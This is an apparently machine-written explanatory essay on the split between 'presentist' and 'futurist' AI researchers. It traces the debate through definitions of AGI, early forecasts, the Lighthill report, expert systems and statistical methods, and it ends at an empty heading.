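# The presentist position in AI: its origins and its case against AI futurism

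## Who are the presentists and the futurists in AI?

Presentists and futurists are two loose camps among artificial intelligence (AI) researchers and commentators. Presentists want people to focus on AI that exists now or that engineers will soon build, while futurists want them to focus on AI that may come later and could transform the world, such as machines that match or surpass human thinking in all areas. The disagreement affects which systems scientists try to build and which dangers governments prepare for.

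Seth Baum, who studies global catastrophic risks (dangers that could badly damage civilisation worldwide), coined the two labels. In *Reconciliation Between Factions Focused on Near-Term and Long-Term Artificial Intelligence*, Baum (2018) summarised the presentist claim as "Attention should go to existing and near-term AI" and the futurist claim as "Attention should go to the potential for radically transformative long-term AI." Baum was not a presentist himself. He wrote that he meant neither to criticise nor to advocate either side, and he hoped to find work that both could support. In an earlier column for the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, Baum (2016) had described the same two groups without naming them. One wanted action now against machines that might be decades or centuries away, because the catastrophe could be so large, while the other thought the fear speculative and premature.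 The people Baum called presentists seldom use the word for themselves.

The word also has older meanings. In the philosophy of time, presentism is the view that only present things exist, which is unrelated to Baum's term. Some ethicists use "presentist" for the view that only people alive now matter morally. In a later paper, *Medium-Term Artificial Intelligence and Society* (2020), Baum noted that this ethical view gives its holders a reason to rank near-term AI first. But a presentist about AI need not hold it, and can care a great deal about future generations while thinking that nobody can usefully study the machines those generations will live with.

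### Narrow AI, general AI and superintelligence

A narrow AI is a system built for one task or domain, such as AlphaGo, which plays Go, or AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind report, describes both as superhuman in a single domain. A narrow system is therefore not necessarily a weak one. A pocket calculator is superhuman at arithmetic and can do nothing else, while the first large language models (programs that learn to predict the next word of a text) were general but barely articulate, as Musser points out in *AI labs are claiming "AGI" is imminent* (2026).

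Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is AI that can do what people can do across most domains. Mark Gubrud used the phrase in 1997, according to a collection of definitions in *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (2025). In 2002 the researchers Ben Goertzel, Shane Legg and Peter Voss chose it as the title of a book. Voss and a co-author explain why in *Why We Don't Have AGI Yet* (2023). "Artificial intelligence" had once meant machines that think, learn and reason as people do, but over the decades it had come to mean narrow AI, so the original goal needed a new name.

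Researchers and companies still disagree about what would count as AGI. Genewein and colleagues require roughly median human performance on most cognitive tasks. Hendrycks and colleagues proposed in 2025 that an AGI should match or exceed the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) sets that definition in the context of human intelligence testing. OpenAI has used the phrase "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". A system could meet one of these standards and miss another. For instance, if "work" includes physical labour, OpenAI's wording requires capable robots, unlike the two cognitive definitions.

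People disagree about whether anyone has built an AGI yet. After OpenAI released its model GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, the company's president, Greg Brockman, said he personally thought "we're there", and Jensen Huang, the head of the chip maker Nvidia, said that AGI had arrived. The AGI Society, an association in this field, observed in *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) that neither man gave a definition or a test. No generally accepted test exists. Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google thinks that the language models of 2023 already qualified. Goertzel, who has used Astra, told Musser that it still lacks a creative spark.

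Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds people in nearly all intellectual work. Genewein and colleagues require a superintelligence to outperform large, well-coordinated groups of experts in virtually every field. As an example of such a group, they imagine tens of thousands of experts working on one problem for ten years with the technology of 2010. Nobody has built a system that meets this standard.

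### Near-term and long-term AI

People often use "near-term" and "long-term" to describe when a kind of AI will arrive. In Baum's plain-language summary of his 2018 paper, near-term AI is AI that exists or that someone could build within a few years. His 2020 paper, *Medium-Term Artificial Intelligence and Society*, is more careful. It lists six scales for separating the near term from the long term: date, feasibility, certainty, capability, impact and urgency. Baum then chose one scale to define the near term and another to define the long term. Near-term AI already exists or is under active development along a clear path, with no major research breakthrough needed. Driverless cars and software for medical diagnosis were typical examples when he wrote. Long-term AI has at least human-level general intelligence, so any proposed example is as disputed as an example of AGI.

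Baum accepted that these definitions have some odd results. In his example, the American air force fits current AI to its B-52H bombers, which it plans to fly through the 2050s, and that software remains near-term AI for as long as it is used. A human-level machine completed next year would be long-term AI. The two categories can overlap. If a company has a clear path to human-level AI, its project is near-term by feasibility and long-term by capability. Baum also tied his terms to the time of writing, 2019 and 2020, so AI that seemed remote then may be near-term now.

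The choice of scales also helps explain why presentists and futurists often talk past each other. According to Baum, presentists usually stress feasibility, certainty and urgency, while futurists stress capability and impact. A presentist's claim that little is known about some future machine doesn't contradict a futurist's claim that much would depend on it. They disagree only when they try to decide what to do about a possibility that is important but poorly understood.

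### Two kinds of presentist

Some of Baum's presentists are researchers who prefer to build working systems, and others are critics who study how AI affects society now. We can call them builders and critics, although some people are both.

Builders are by far the larger group, since most AI research is presentist, according to Baum. He attributed their preference partly to a practical temperament, because they like to work on actual systems and distrust speculation, especially about possibilities that seem strange or fantastic. Andrew Ng, for example, has argued that "the future is so uncertain" that one cannot meaningfully plan for very advanced AI. Builders also regard long-term AI as outside normal science because nobody can run an experiment on a machine that does not exist. Baum thought that academic rewards strengthened this view. The US National Science Foundation judges proposals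 on both intellectual merit and broader impacts, but he said it is intellectual merit that wins grants and places in the best journals. A researcher therefore gains little by arguing that long-term AI might matter enormously to society.

Some researchers also avoided work on advanced future AI to protect their reputations. In his 2010 history of the field, the AI researcher Nils Nilsson described colleagues who feared "losing our respectability". Goertzel, who felt this pressure himself, told Musser that in the 1990s anyone who talked about building real thinking machines looked like "a nutcase". Baum traced the attitude to the AI winter, a period of reduced funding and interest after early predictions had failed. He thought fear of another cycle of hype and disappointment led some presentists to resent any mention of long-term AI.

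The critics' concerns are social. Kate Crawford, then a principal researcher at Microsoft, wrote in 2016 about racism and sexism in the algorithms that classify people, including software that courts use to assess defendants. Other critics work on military robots, the safety of medical and driverless systems, or job losses. Baum pointed out that the public is receptive to the critics, since voters and politicians tend to favour near-term issues of every kind. At a series of White House events on AI in 2016, many speakers urged a focus on short-term concerns.

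Baum explains the critics' motives less fully than the builders'. A welcoming audience helps explain why people listen to critics, but says less about why critics care. Baum also suggested that presentists begin with an interest in a certain type of AI and then turn to its social effects. That seems right for someone like Ronald Arkin, a roboticist who wrote about the ethics of robots in war. It is less convincing for someone concerned first with discrimination who studies AI because employers and courts now use it to sort people. Baum came closer to describing such people in his 2020 paper, where he allowed that some presentists care about social justice or armed conflict itself and would have reason to follow those concerns into later AI too. Both papers rest on his reading, observation and dealings with the two camps, and neither reports a survey of motives.

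Builders and critics need separate treatment because different facts would change their minds. Builders argue mostly that we don't yet know enough to do good work on machines so unlike our own. If AGI came within reach, that argument would no longer hold, and a consistent builder would start working on AGI. Critics argue that present harms should take priority. Their argument could still hold after AGI arrived, since a person wrongly refused a job by an algorithm would be no better off. Evidence that present harms already receive plenty of attention would weaken the critics' argument but not the builders'.

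### Two roots of futurism

Baum found two sources of futurism as well. One is an intellectual ambition to build a mind. In his 2008 doctoral thesis, Legg called advanced general AI "the grand dream of artificial intelligence", and Baum described the few researchers who pursued it as willing to accept that their work might have little immediate use. Many of them also share a technical belief that Goertzel named the core AGI hypothesis, which holds that building systems with broad scope and a strong ability to generalise is "at bottom qualitatively different" from building narrow ones. If so, improving narrow systems will not eventually produce a general one, and AGI needs its own research programme. If the hypothesis is wrong, builders could reach AGI without ever aiming for it. Goertzel acknowledged in *Generative AI vs. AGI* (2023) that AI researchers are nowhere near a consensus on whether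 the boundary between narrow and general AI is continuous, though most researchers around the AGI conference series had worked from some version of his hypothesis.

The other source is an ethical concern for the long run. People who count future lives equally with present ones, and who believe that some AI could redirect the course of civilisation, conclude that even a small chance of such AI deserves attention. Baum remarked that this outlook is not fundamentally about AI. Transformative AI competes for their attention with nuclear war and global warming, and hardly at all with near-term AI. He thought this explained why futurism attracts so many philosophers and cosmologists.

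A futurist may or may not fear AI. Goertzel has spent his career trying to build general intelligence, while the philosopher Nick Bostrom became famous for a book about the dangers of building it. Baum's definition covers both men because both think transformative AI deserves attention now.

### Who belongs to each camp

Baum called his division a generalisation, writing that some AI experts support both core claims and a few may support neither. The claims as worded don't contradict each other, and they compete only to the extent that attention, money or talent is scarce. Later writers also found the boundary unclear. Charlotte Stix and Matthijs Maas, in *Bridging the Gap* (2021), described "fuzzy" communities whose members hold overlapping sets of beliefs. Prunkl and Whittlestone (2020) argued that the contrast between near and long term captures the real differences poorly, and replaced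 it with four separate dimensions. The advocacy group AlgorithmWatch shows how both claims can be held at once. In *Engaging with Long term AI Risk Narratives* (2025), it takes long-term risks seriously and rejects AGI as the sole focus of debate, while its own work deals with AI in the present and the near future.

Some people do stand fairly clearly on one side. Among the presentists are:

- **Andrew Ng**, an AI researcher who helped start Google Brain, once compared worry about advanced AI to worry about "overpopulation on Mars". In September 2026 he called extinction warnings "much more science fiction than science", as Constantin reported in *Andrew Ng calls the AI extinction warnings science fiction* (2026).
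- **Oren Etzioni**, also an AI researcher, suggested in 2016 that AI more than 25 years away was not worth attention.
- **Rodney Brooks**, a roboticist who co-founded the company iRobot, directed MIT's AI laboratory from 1997 to 2003, as Wladawsky-Berger (2025) notes. Baum did not list him, but he is a prominent builder who has checked his own technology predictions in public every year since 2018, a practice that Brooks, in *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions*, promised to continue in a new form.
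- **Kate Crawford**, the critic of biased algorithms, called fear of superintelligence "a distraction from the very real problems with artificial intelligence today".
- **Ryan Calo**, a legal scholar, argues that AI's challenges to individuals and society in the very short term are pressing enough to come first.

Among the futurists are:

- **I. J. Good**, a mathematician, warned in 1965 that an "ultraintelligent" machine could improve itself and leave human intelligence far behind.
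- **Ben Goertzel** helped to popularise the term AGI and has worked for decades to build one.
- **Shane Legg**, who wrote his thesis on machine superintelligence, works at Google DeepMind and is a co-author of *From AGI to ASI*.
- **Nick Bostrom** wrote *Superintelligence* (2014), the book that did most to bring the futurist case to a wide public.
- **Stuart Russell**, an AI researcher, answered Etzioni in 2016 together with the political scientist Allan Dafoe. They argued that an event can deserve concern today even if it lies more than 25 years ahead.

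## Did the turn to narrow AI begin with the AI winter?

Baum dated the start of presentism to the AI winter. "Here began the presentist faction," he wrote of the years after early predictions of human-level AI had failed. In his account, most researchers then stopped trying to build general intelligence and built narrow systems instead, and mainstream AI came to stand for narrow work and a rejection of futurism.

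Baum told this story in a few sentences and did not say when the winter happened. Writers on the history of AI use the term for two periods, one in the mid-1970s and one from the late 1980s, and some deny that the earlier one happened. The order of events matters because if researchers narrowed their aims while money was still plentiful, a shortage of money can't have changed their minds.

### What the early forecasters said

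Muehlhauser (2016), writing for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, found the original sources of many early forecasts and read them in context. He concluded that excitement about human-level AI peaked between 1956 and 1973, though some famous forecasts were less wild than people now suppose.

His main example is Herbert Simon, one of the field's founders. In 1957 Simon said that a computer would be the world chess champion within ten years. In 1960 he predicted that within twenty years machines would be capable of "doing any work that a man can do". Muehlhauser doubts that Simon meant human-level AI, because Simon went on to say that people would keep a comparative advantage in some jobs, such as operating earth-moving equipment or serving customers face to face. But this context weakens Simon's forecast about jobs more than his forecast about machines. If a machine is a hundred times faster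 than a person at accounts but only twice as fast at digging, it still makes economic sense to have the person dig, although the machine is better at both. Simon's reputation for boldness seems fair, given a blunter passage from 1960 that the historian Thomas Haigh quotes in *There Was No ‘First AI Winter’* (2023), a column in Communications of the ACM. In it, Simon expected machines that could replace "any and all human functions in organizations" in much less than 25 years.

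In 1959 I. J. Good, who later warned of an "ultraintelligent" machine, guessed that a really useful artificial brain would take 20 years, multiplied or divided by one and a half, which put it between 1972 and 1989. He was assuming that somebody would build one within a century, which he thought more likely than not. In 1962 he guessed 1978. By 1970 his estimate for an ultraintelligent machine had slipped to about 1994, give or take ten years.

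Marvin Minsky, who led AI research at MIT, said in 1961 that machines might surpass people in general intelligence "within our lifetime". In 1967 he was convinced that the problem of creating AI would be mostly solved within a generation.

The most startling forecast of the period is probably not genuine. In 1970 the journalist Brad Darrach, writing in *Life* magazine, quoted Minsky as expecting a machine with average human intelligence in three to eight years. Minsky denied saying it and later called the quotation "made up". Bertram Raphael, a researcher who had spent much time with Darrach, complained that the article contained other imaginary quotations and described scenes Darrach never saw. Darrach also wrote that a robot called Shakey could explore the moon for months, when it could barely get along a straight corridor, and he gave Alan Turing's first name as Ronald. Minsky's own memory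 is also hard to check. He recalled believing at the time that AI might take anything from four to four hundred years, but the earliest record Muehlhauser found of him endorsing that range dates from 1981. Baum's case does not need the *Life* quotation, since Simon, Good and Minsky all made bold forecasts elsewhere.

Other scientists never shared their confidence. In 1961 Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, suggested that tasks such as recognising patterns and translating languages might need a new type of computer. At the same meeting John Pierce of Bell Labs responded to Minsky's predictions by asking, "how long do we have to wait? Will I live so long?" Most early AI publications contained no forecast, so the famous forecasts are a poor guide to what a typical researcher believed.

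A 1972 survey is a better guide. In it, 67 British and American computer scientists working in or near machine intelligence estimated when computers would show intelligence at the level of an adult human. Of these, 27% said within 20 years, 32% said between 20 and 50 years, and 42% said more than 50 years. (The total is 101% because of rounding.) About three-quarters thought human-level AI would not arrive before 1992, well after the dates of about 1980 that Simon and Good had given in the early 1960s. Yet nearly six in ten still expected it within 50 years. Nobody asked the respondents how confident they were or what they were working on. But the survey suggests that, before the best-known attack on their field was published, many specialists had already become patient about general AI without giving up on it.

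### The Lighthill report

That attack came from Britain. The Science Research Council, which funded university research, was receiving more and more applications for AI projects and wanted an outsider's opinion. It asked Sir James Lighthill, an applied mathematician at Cambridge, to write a report, and he spent two months reading and talking to researchers. Haigh, however, writes that the council commissioned the report to justify withdrawing money from Donald Michie's laboratory in Edinburgh, the country's most important centre for AI.

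In *Artificial Intelligence*, Lighthill (1972) divided the field into three categories. Category A was advanced automation, which meant replacing people with machines for specific purposes, such as reading print or working out the structure of chemicals. Category C was the use of computers to model the brain and nervous system. Category B was supposed to connect the two, and the letter stood for both "bridge" and "building robots". Lighthill used "robot" for any device that mimicked human abilities without doing a useful job, even one without a body, such as a program that solved puzzles or played chess.

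Lighthill found respectable work in automation and brain modelling, though less than people had hoped. He condemned category B, which he thought worth funding only if it produced ideas that the other two categories could use. He believed it was failing to do so. Robots needed large amounts of computer time to tell simple objects apart. The best chess programs played like good club players, mostly because of the human skill put into scoring positions. He called a program that could solve problems over a wide range of subjects the field's "coveted long-term goal", but thought it seemed "as remote as ever".

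His general explanation was the combinatorial explosion, the rapid growth in the number of possibilities as a program has more items to combine. A program that must find which combination of 10 stored facts solves a problem has 1,023 possible combinations to search. With 20 facts there are about a million, and with 30 about a billion, because each new fact doubles the total. Faster computers help very little, since a machine a thousand times faster can handle only about ten more facts in the same time.

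Specialist knowledge helps much more. If an expert can rule out 15 of the 30 facts in advance, only 32,767 combinations remain. Lighthill's favourite example was Dendral, a Stanford program that worked out the structure of molecules from laboratory measurements. Nilsson (2010), in *The Quest for Artificial Intelligence*, describes one compound with 14,715,813 possible structures. Dendral used chemists' knowledge of how molecules break apart in a mass spectrometer, an instrument that weighs the fragments, to cut the number to 1,284,792. Data from a second instrument left only one.

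Lighthill also considered the best evidence against his view. Terry Winograd, a doctoral student at MIT, had written a program called SHRDLU that could discuss coloured blocks on a simulated table in English and move them on request. Lighthill admired it, but pointed out that a large computer was only just powerful enough to hold a slow conversation about blocks, and he expected the combinatorial explosion to defeat any attempt to widen the subject. Winograd came to a similar view. According to Haigh's later column, *How the AI Boom Went Bust*, Winograd said that he had carefully scripted the famous conversation and that the program was never reliable even within its tiny world.

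Lighthill predicted that AI would split over the next 25 years. Automation would move closer to engineering and industry, brain modelling closer to psychology and biology, and robot-building would lose prestige and then funding. The links between each kind of research and its field of application would eventually "rupture the always fragile unity" of AI. He refused to look beyond the year 2000 because he thought such speculation was too uncertain to guide present decisions about research. Four decades later, Andrew Ng gave much the same reason for ignoring advanced AI.

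### McCarthy's reply

John McCarthy, who had founded Stanford's AI laboratory, thought that Lighthill had left out the main subject. In his reply, *Review of “Artificial Intelligence: A General Survey”*, he wrote that AI researchers study the structure of information and of problem-solving independently of applications and of how brains do it. Playing chess, for example, seems to require looking ahead, whether the player is a person or a computer. A scientist can investigate how looking ahead works without trying to develop a product or explain the brain. Lighthill's scheme had no separate category for this kind of science, so he put it in category B and judged it by how much it helped the other two categories.

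McCarthy also objected to one of Lighthill's comparisons. Lighthill had praised an automatic landing system for aircraft that used ordinary control engineering and outperformed human pilots. McCarthy replied that the system relied on radio signals and a straight, clear runway, and that a machine would need AI to land on an unprepared dirt strip that might have cows or potholes on it. He also said that researchers had known about the combinatorial explosion from the beginning and had developed many of their methods to contain it.

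This is a good answer to Lighthill's classification, but a weaker defense of the field's results. McCarthy called the field "only moderately successful". He admitted that some colleagues had invented schemes for solving any problem and had published predictions based on them that proved wrong. He expected that one such scheme would probably work eventually, and asked inventors to be more guarded in the meantime. McCarthy therefore rejected the forecasts without becoming a presentist, because he kept the goal of general intelligence.

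Nilsson writes that the report led to a substantial reduction in AI research in Britain and ended work on Freddy, the Edinburgh robot. Michie called the outcome "an outrage". The council still paid for some AI, including a planning program that Austin Tate wrote in Edinburgh in 1975 and 1976 with specialists in operations research, the mathematics of running organisations efficiently. So the projects that survived could be close to practical use, as Lighthill had recommended.

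But Lighthill was describing a move towards specialised programs that had already begun. Researchers in automation had found that their programs succeeded only when given a great deal of detailed knowledge about one subject, and he said this conclusion was "rapidly gaining acceptance".

### Military money with conditions

In the United States the pressure came from Congress. During the Vietnam War many politicians wanted military research budgets to serve military needs. On 19 November 1969 Congress passed the Mansfield Amendment, which allowed the Defense Department to pay for basic research only if the work had "a direct and apparent relationship" to a particular military task. This mattered a great deal to AI because the department's Advanced Research Projects Agency (ARPA) reportedly spent more on AI in the 1960s than the rest of the world combined, mostly at MIT and Stanford. ARPA had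 also given researchers unusual freedom, since they did not have to compete formally for grants or promise specific results.

Haigh dates the legal limits on ARPA to 1973, when Congress passed legislation that named the agency explicitly. Nilsson, who quotes the 1969 act, shows that the pressure began earlier. The agency added "Defense" to its name in March 1972, becoming DARPA. That same year it stopped funding Shakey, a robot Nilsson worked on at SRI, a research institute in California. His group then persuaded DARPA to fund a "computer-based consultant" that planned a job and told a person how to carry it out. By his account, this was largely the Shakey research again with a human in place of the robot, so the group could keep studying planning and vision while giving DARPA an application.

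Nilsson gives two reasons why the field moved towards practical applications from the early 1970s. AI methods had become powerful enough to make such work look feasible, and, "perhaps more importantly", military sponsors had to obey the amendment. Sponsors changed what they would fund, but they did not stop funding the field. In a passage that Muehlhauser quotes, Nilsson writes that the promise of important applications kept overall funding steady through the 1970s, despite the trouble that the amendment and Lighthill's report caused for basic research.

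An earlier funding cut fits Baum's account even less well. In 1966 a committee reported that nobody had produced machine translation of general scientific text and that nobody was about to. The US government then cancelled its funding for translation projects. Translation was a single task with an obvious use, which made it one of the more practical things AI researchers had attempted. Funding cuts did not always push people from general AI towards narrow AI, because narrow projects could lose funding too.

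### How an expert system works

The systems that came to dominate AI in the 1980s were expert systems, programs that apply rules taken from human specialists. One of the best known was R1, also called XCON, which the computer maker Digital Equipment used to check customers' orders. A customer might ask for a set of parts that would not work together, and the program had to find out what was missing. A toy version needs only four rules:

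1. If the order includes a disk drive and no disk controller, add a disk controller.
2. If the order includes a disk controller, the main cabinet is full and there is no second cabinet, add a second cabinet.
3. If the order includes a second cabinet without a power supply, add a power supply.
4. If the order includes a second cabinet and no connecting cable, add a cable.

Suppose a customer orders a computer with a full cabinet and one disk drive. The program compares the order with each rule. Only rule 1 applies, so the program adds a controller. This change makes rule 2 apply, so it adds a second cabinet. It then follows rules 3 and 4 to add a power supply and a cable, and stops when no more rules apply. The customer didn't mention any of these four additions, but an experienced engineer would have known that the computer needed them.

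In his later column, Haigh describes how "knowledge engineers" interviewed a specialist, wrote down candidate rules and ran them on test cases. When the program made a mistake, they could follow the chain of rules back to the error and ask the specialist how to correct it. R1 started with 480 rules. Rules could be highly technical. Under one of Dendral's rules, the program inferred a ketone, a chemical group, if the measurements contained two peaks whose masses had a particular sum and which met several other conditions.

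The General Problem Solver, which Simon and Allen Newell had developed with a colleague in the late 1950s, used a general method. A user gave it a starting position, a goal and a list of permitted actions. The program looked for a difference between the position and the goal, then picked an action that would reduce it. If the action was not yet possible, making it possible became a smaller goal. For the customer's order, the goal would be a computer with a working disk drive. The drive has to connect to a controller, so getting a controller becomes a smaller goal, and finding room for the controller becomes another. The same procedure could solve a logic puzzle if the user described it in the right form.

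In principle, then, both programs could complete the order, but their designers expected that ability to come from different sources. Newell and Simon relied on a method of reasoning that would work on many subjects. With a realistic catalogue of parts, however, that method has a huge number of possible actions to consider, and the combinatorial explosion returns. The designers of expert systems relied on rules that limited the program to the few actions worth taking. Edward Feigenbaum, the computer scientist who led the work on Dendral, held that a program's power to solve problems comes mainly from specialist knowledge and only secondarily from its method of reasoning, so good programs had to be "knowledge-rich, even if they are methods-poor". He called this the knowledge principle.

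The drawback is that the four rules for disk drives are useless for anything else. Feigenbaum's group did find a way to reuse part of an expert system. After building Mycin, which diagnosed blood infections, they removed the medical rules and kept the part that applied them, which they called Emycin. Other people could load Emycin with rules from their own subjects, but each finished system could still handle only what its rules covered.

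Companies liked the results. Muehlhauser quotes a standard textbook as saying that by 1986 R1 was saving Digital Equipment an estimated $40 million a year. According to Haigh, the claim came from the company itself, and its figure of more than $40 million covered both R1 and a related system. By 1989 the company also had 59 technical staff looking after its expert systems, so its net gain depended on how much it spent on them. Even so, a builder could point to a narrow program that did useful work for a paying customer, a kind of success that the General Problem Solver never had.

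### Three ways to date the change

There is no recorded date on which AI researchers gave up on general intelligence, and those who have looked for one disagree about the period as a whole.

| Source | When researchers changed their aims | State of the field |
|---|---|---|
| Baum | At the start of the AI winter, which he does not date | Muted after early predictions failed |
| Nilsson | During the 1970s | A boom from about 1975 to 1985 |
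| Haigh | From the late 1960s through the 1970s | Steady growth in the 1970s, and a winter from the late 1980s |
| Muehlhauser | By the early to mid-1970s | Little talk of human-level AI after about 1973 |

Nilsson (1995), an AI researcher who regretted the turn to narrow AI, recalled in *Eye on the Prize* that the main goal of early AI had been a program with the general problem-solving abilities of a person. He wrote that the emphasis moved in the 1970s to what he called performance programs, which were highly competent in one limited area. One reason he gave was that general systems had turned out to be very hard to build.

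Haigh challenges the idea that the 1970s were an AI winter. By his count, the AI group within the Association for Computing Machinery, the main professional society for computer scientists, had 1,241 members in 1973, about twice as many as in 1969. By the middle of 1978, near the end of what people usually call the worst years, it had 3,500. The association as a whole grew by less than half between 1969 and 1978. Conference attendance also rose, from about 600 at the first large international AI meeting in 1969 to nearly 1,000 in 1977.

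These figures measure interest rather than funding, and a researcher could join a society while losing a grant. Haigh accepts that the few famous laboratories that depended on DARPA may well have suffered. He points out that people from those laboratories were the most likely to give keynote speeches and write memoirs, so later accounts may describe their bad years as the whole field's. His evidence is still a serious problem for Baum, because the number of people interested in AI nearly tripled during the decade in which the field became narrower.

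Muehlhauser looked instead at 65 published predictions of human-level AI by named individuals, which a research project had collected. Only three dated from between 1971 and 1992, two by the roboticist Hans Moravec and one by the AI scientist David Waltz. All three were based on trends in computing power, and none had much to do with expert systems. The small number doesn't show that experts had stopped writing about human-level AI. The collection contained only five pre-1971 forecasts by the earliest AI scientists, so the drop is small, and Muehlhauser also came across forecasts that the collectors had missed. Scientists could also expect human-level AI without publishing a forecast. In 1972 Lighthill was still getting letters from respected scientists who expected an all-purpose intelligence in the 1980s.

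The histories Muehlhauser read are stronger evidence than the count. They agree that by the early to mid-1970s, if not sooner, most researchers had begun to see how hard human-level AI would be and to avoid optimistic predictions. Daniel Crevier's history describes older researchers who realised that their schedules had been far too optimistic and later warned younger colleagues against promising too much.

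### The panel that named the winter

The phrase "AI winter" dates from 1984, when the expert-system boom was near its height. Start-ups were selling software, large corporations were setting up AI groups, and governments in Japan, the United States and Europe were spending heavily. At that year's meeting of the American Association for Artificial Intelligence, Drew McDermott of Yale introduced a panel called "The Dark Ages of AI". He spoke of a "deep unease" among researchers who had been in the field for more than about four years. They feared that expectations had risen too high and that this would end in disaster.

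McDermott described a worst case for the next five years. The new computing programmes of the US military and Japan would fail. Every start-up would collapse, large companies would lose interest, and researchers would rename their projects because nobody would fund anything connected with AI. He said some people called this the AI winter, after the nuclear winter that scientists feared would follow a nuclear war. He thought it unlikely, but wanted his colleagues to prevent it by disciplining themselves and educating the public. According to Haigh, the worst case came true by the end of the decade, much as McDermott had described.

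So the term "AI winter" first referred to a possible collapse in the market for narrow AI. The expectations that worried McDermott were largely about commercial products, though Japan's project and a few journalists had grander ambitions. By 1984 the move to specialised systems had gone so far that researchers were worrying about what would happen when those systems disappointed people.

The unease does fit one part of Baum's account. People who remembered the forecasts of the 1960s were afraid of repeating them. But the shortage of money had not made everyone cautious at the time, and it could tempt people to promise more. Patrick Winston, who directed MIT's AI laboratory, told *Fortune* in 1982 that when funding was hard to get, researchers had found themselves "locked into ever-increasing exaggeration".

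### Which came first

The turn to narrow AI began before the AI winter. Feigenbaum's group was working on Dendral in the 1960s, and Nilsson finds the knowledge principle implicit in a paper that Feigenbaum gave in 1968, a year before the Mansfield Amendment and four years before Lighthill's report. The change spread through the field during the 1970s, while the field's membership was growing. The general collapse of funding and interest came in the late 1980s, after narrow systems had made AI a commercial success.

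Baum could answer that the mid-1970s were an AI winter for the laboratories that mattered most to his argument. Those at MIT, Stanford and Edinburgh had done much of the work on general intelligence, and they were the most exposed to the amendment and to Lighthill's report. This is the best argument for his dating, and it is probably right about Michie's group, whose robot project lost its funding midway. Elsewhere, the cuts seem more to have reinforced a shift that many researchers had already made for technical reasons.

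His account is stronger if it leaves out the AI winter. He is right that researchers made bold predictions about general AI, that the predictions failed, and that the field turned to narrow systems. The failure itself can explain much of that turn. General programs ran into the combinatorial explosion, and programs full of specialist knowledge handled it better. Sponsors wanted applications, so these better-performing programs then became easier to fund.

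Even this explains only what researchers built. Baum's presentists also believe that attention should go to existing and near-term AI, and a person can build narrow systems without believing that. McCarthy still expected a general method to succeed one day. In 1995 Nilsson argued that AI was about to return to its original goal, with programs of general competence that would use the specialised ones as tools, much as people do. We therefore can't tell from the spread of expert systems how many researchers had rejected general AI and how many had merely put it off.

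## Why did narrow work stay mainstream after the 1980s, and who objected?

When the market for expert systems collapsed in the late 1980s, researchers had a reason to go back to general intelligence. Expert systems were brittle, meaning they failed on problems that needed knowledge outside their rules. Nilsson repeats a story in which John McCarthy tried out Mycin, a program for diagnosing blood infections, by entering a male patient who had undergone amniocentesis, a test for pregnant women. The program accepted the details because it had no rule about who can be pregnant.

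The computer scientist Douglas Lenat was already trying to write down the everyday knowledge that expert systems lacked, in a project called Cyc. He estimated that recording an encyclopedia's worth would take about 2,000 person-years, after which the program could learn the rest by reading. Haigh puts Cyc's backing at 400 researchers and more than $500 million. The project has since collected about 30 million rules but did not achieve Lenat's larger vision. Most researchers instead looked for narrow problems that they could solve reliably.

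### Sponsors wanted usable results

In 1983 DARPA won money from Congress for a large AI programme by promising direct military applications, with a self-driving vehicle as the test case. DARPA gave up its main vehicle project at the end of 1987, and by 1989 it had cut its budget for this programme and basic AI from $47 million to $31 million. Yet Nilsson notes that Carnegie Mellon University got more money in these years for its work on speech and autonomous vehicles. Researchers with a definite task could still get more funding while their sponsor was cutting back.

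Jacob Schwartz, the mathematician who ran DARPA's computing office from 1987 to 1989, preferred well-defined problems for an intellectual reason. He wrote that AI researchers had succeeded only in particular areas and then failed to reach the broader goals these successes seemed to promise. Like Lighthill, he blamed the combinatorial explosion. He expected faster progress on problems that suited ordinary mathematics, such as working out whether an object of known shape can move past known obstacles without hitting them.

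Researchers did find ways to contain the combinatorial explosion, but often for one problem at a time. Schwartz had called a brute-force search of the fifteen-tile sliding puzzle "completely infeasible". In 1996 Richard Korf and a co-author reported the shortest solutions to a set of 24-tile puzzles, which have nearly 8 × 10²⁴ possible positions. They had found a better way to estimate how far a position was from the solution. The advance was narrow, because an estimate that works for sliding tiles does not help diagnose an infection.

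Companies and public services had even more specific needs. Haigh recounts in *Between the Booms*, another of his columns for Communications of the ACM, that the US Postal Service wanted machines to read ZIP codes and supplied handwritten digits to Bell Labs. Researchers there used them to train a neural network, a program that adjusts the strength of many simple connections until its answers match the examples. By 1996, commercial cheque-reading machines were using the technology. Sponsors like these did not need an opinion about human-level AI, because a digit reader was useful to them whether or not anyone ever built a thinking machine. Researchers could take their money while still hoping for one.

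### Probabilities replaced rules

Researchers also found a better way to solve narrow problems. In the 1970s most AI researchers working on language thought that a program needed knowledge of the world. They liked to compare "Time flies like an arrow" with "Fruit flies like a banana". They thought a program could work out that "flies" is a verb in the first and part of a noun in the second only if it knew that fruit flies exist and time flies do not.

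Fred Jelinek's speech-recognition group at IBM did without such knowledge. Their program relied on how often one word follows another in ordinary English. In a simplified example, a speaker says "ripe pear". From the sound alone, the program gives "bear" a score of 0.6 and "pear" a score of 0.4. In its training text, however, the word after "ripe" is "pear" 2% of the time and "bear" only 0.01% of the time. The program multiplies the two figures for each word:

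- "pear": 0.4 × 0.02 = 0.008
- "bear": 0.6 × 0.0001 = 0.00006

"Pear" wins by a factor of more than 100, although the program contains no rule about fruit or animals.

The method needed a great deal of text. According to Haigh, IBM's best source was 100 million words of legal documents that it had transcribed while defending an antitrust case. By 1984 the system could reliably transcribe speech from a vocabulary of 5,000 words, although a mainframe took all night to process each sentence. IBM then applied the method to translation. By about 1992 statistical methods had displaced hand-written rules in programs that analyse grammar.

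Judea Pearl, a computer scientist, also brought probability into AI, through Bayesian networks that link beliefs to observations. A program revises the probability of each belief as evidence comes in. An expert can read the links and follow the program's reasoning, which nobody can do with IBM's word counts. Pearl later complained that the data-driven systems were "just fitting a curve to data".

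Neither approach had to be narrow. IBM's move from speech to translation showed that one technique could serve several purposes. But researchers still had to collect examples and train a separate system for each task, and tasks with plenty of data were the easiest to choose.

### Test scores made progress visible

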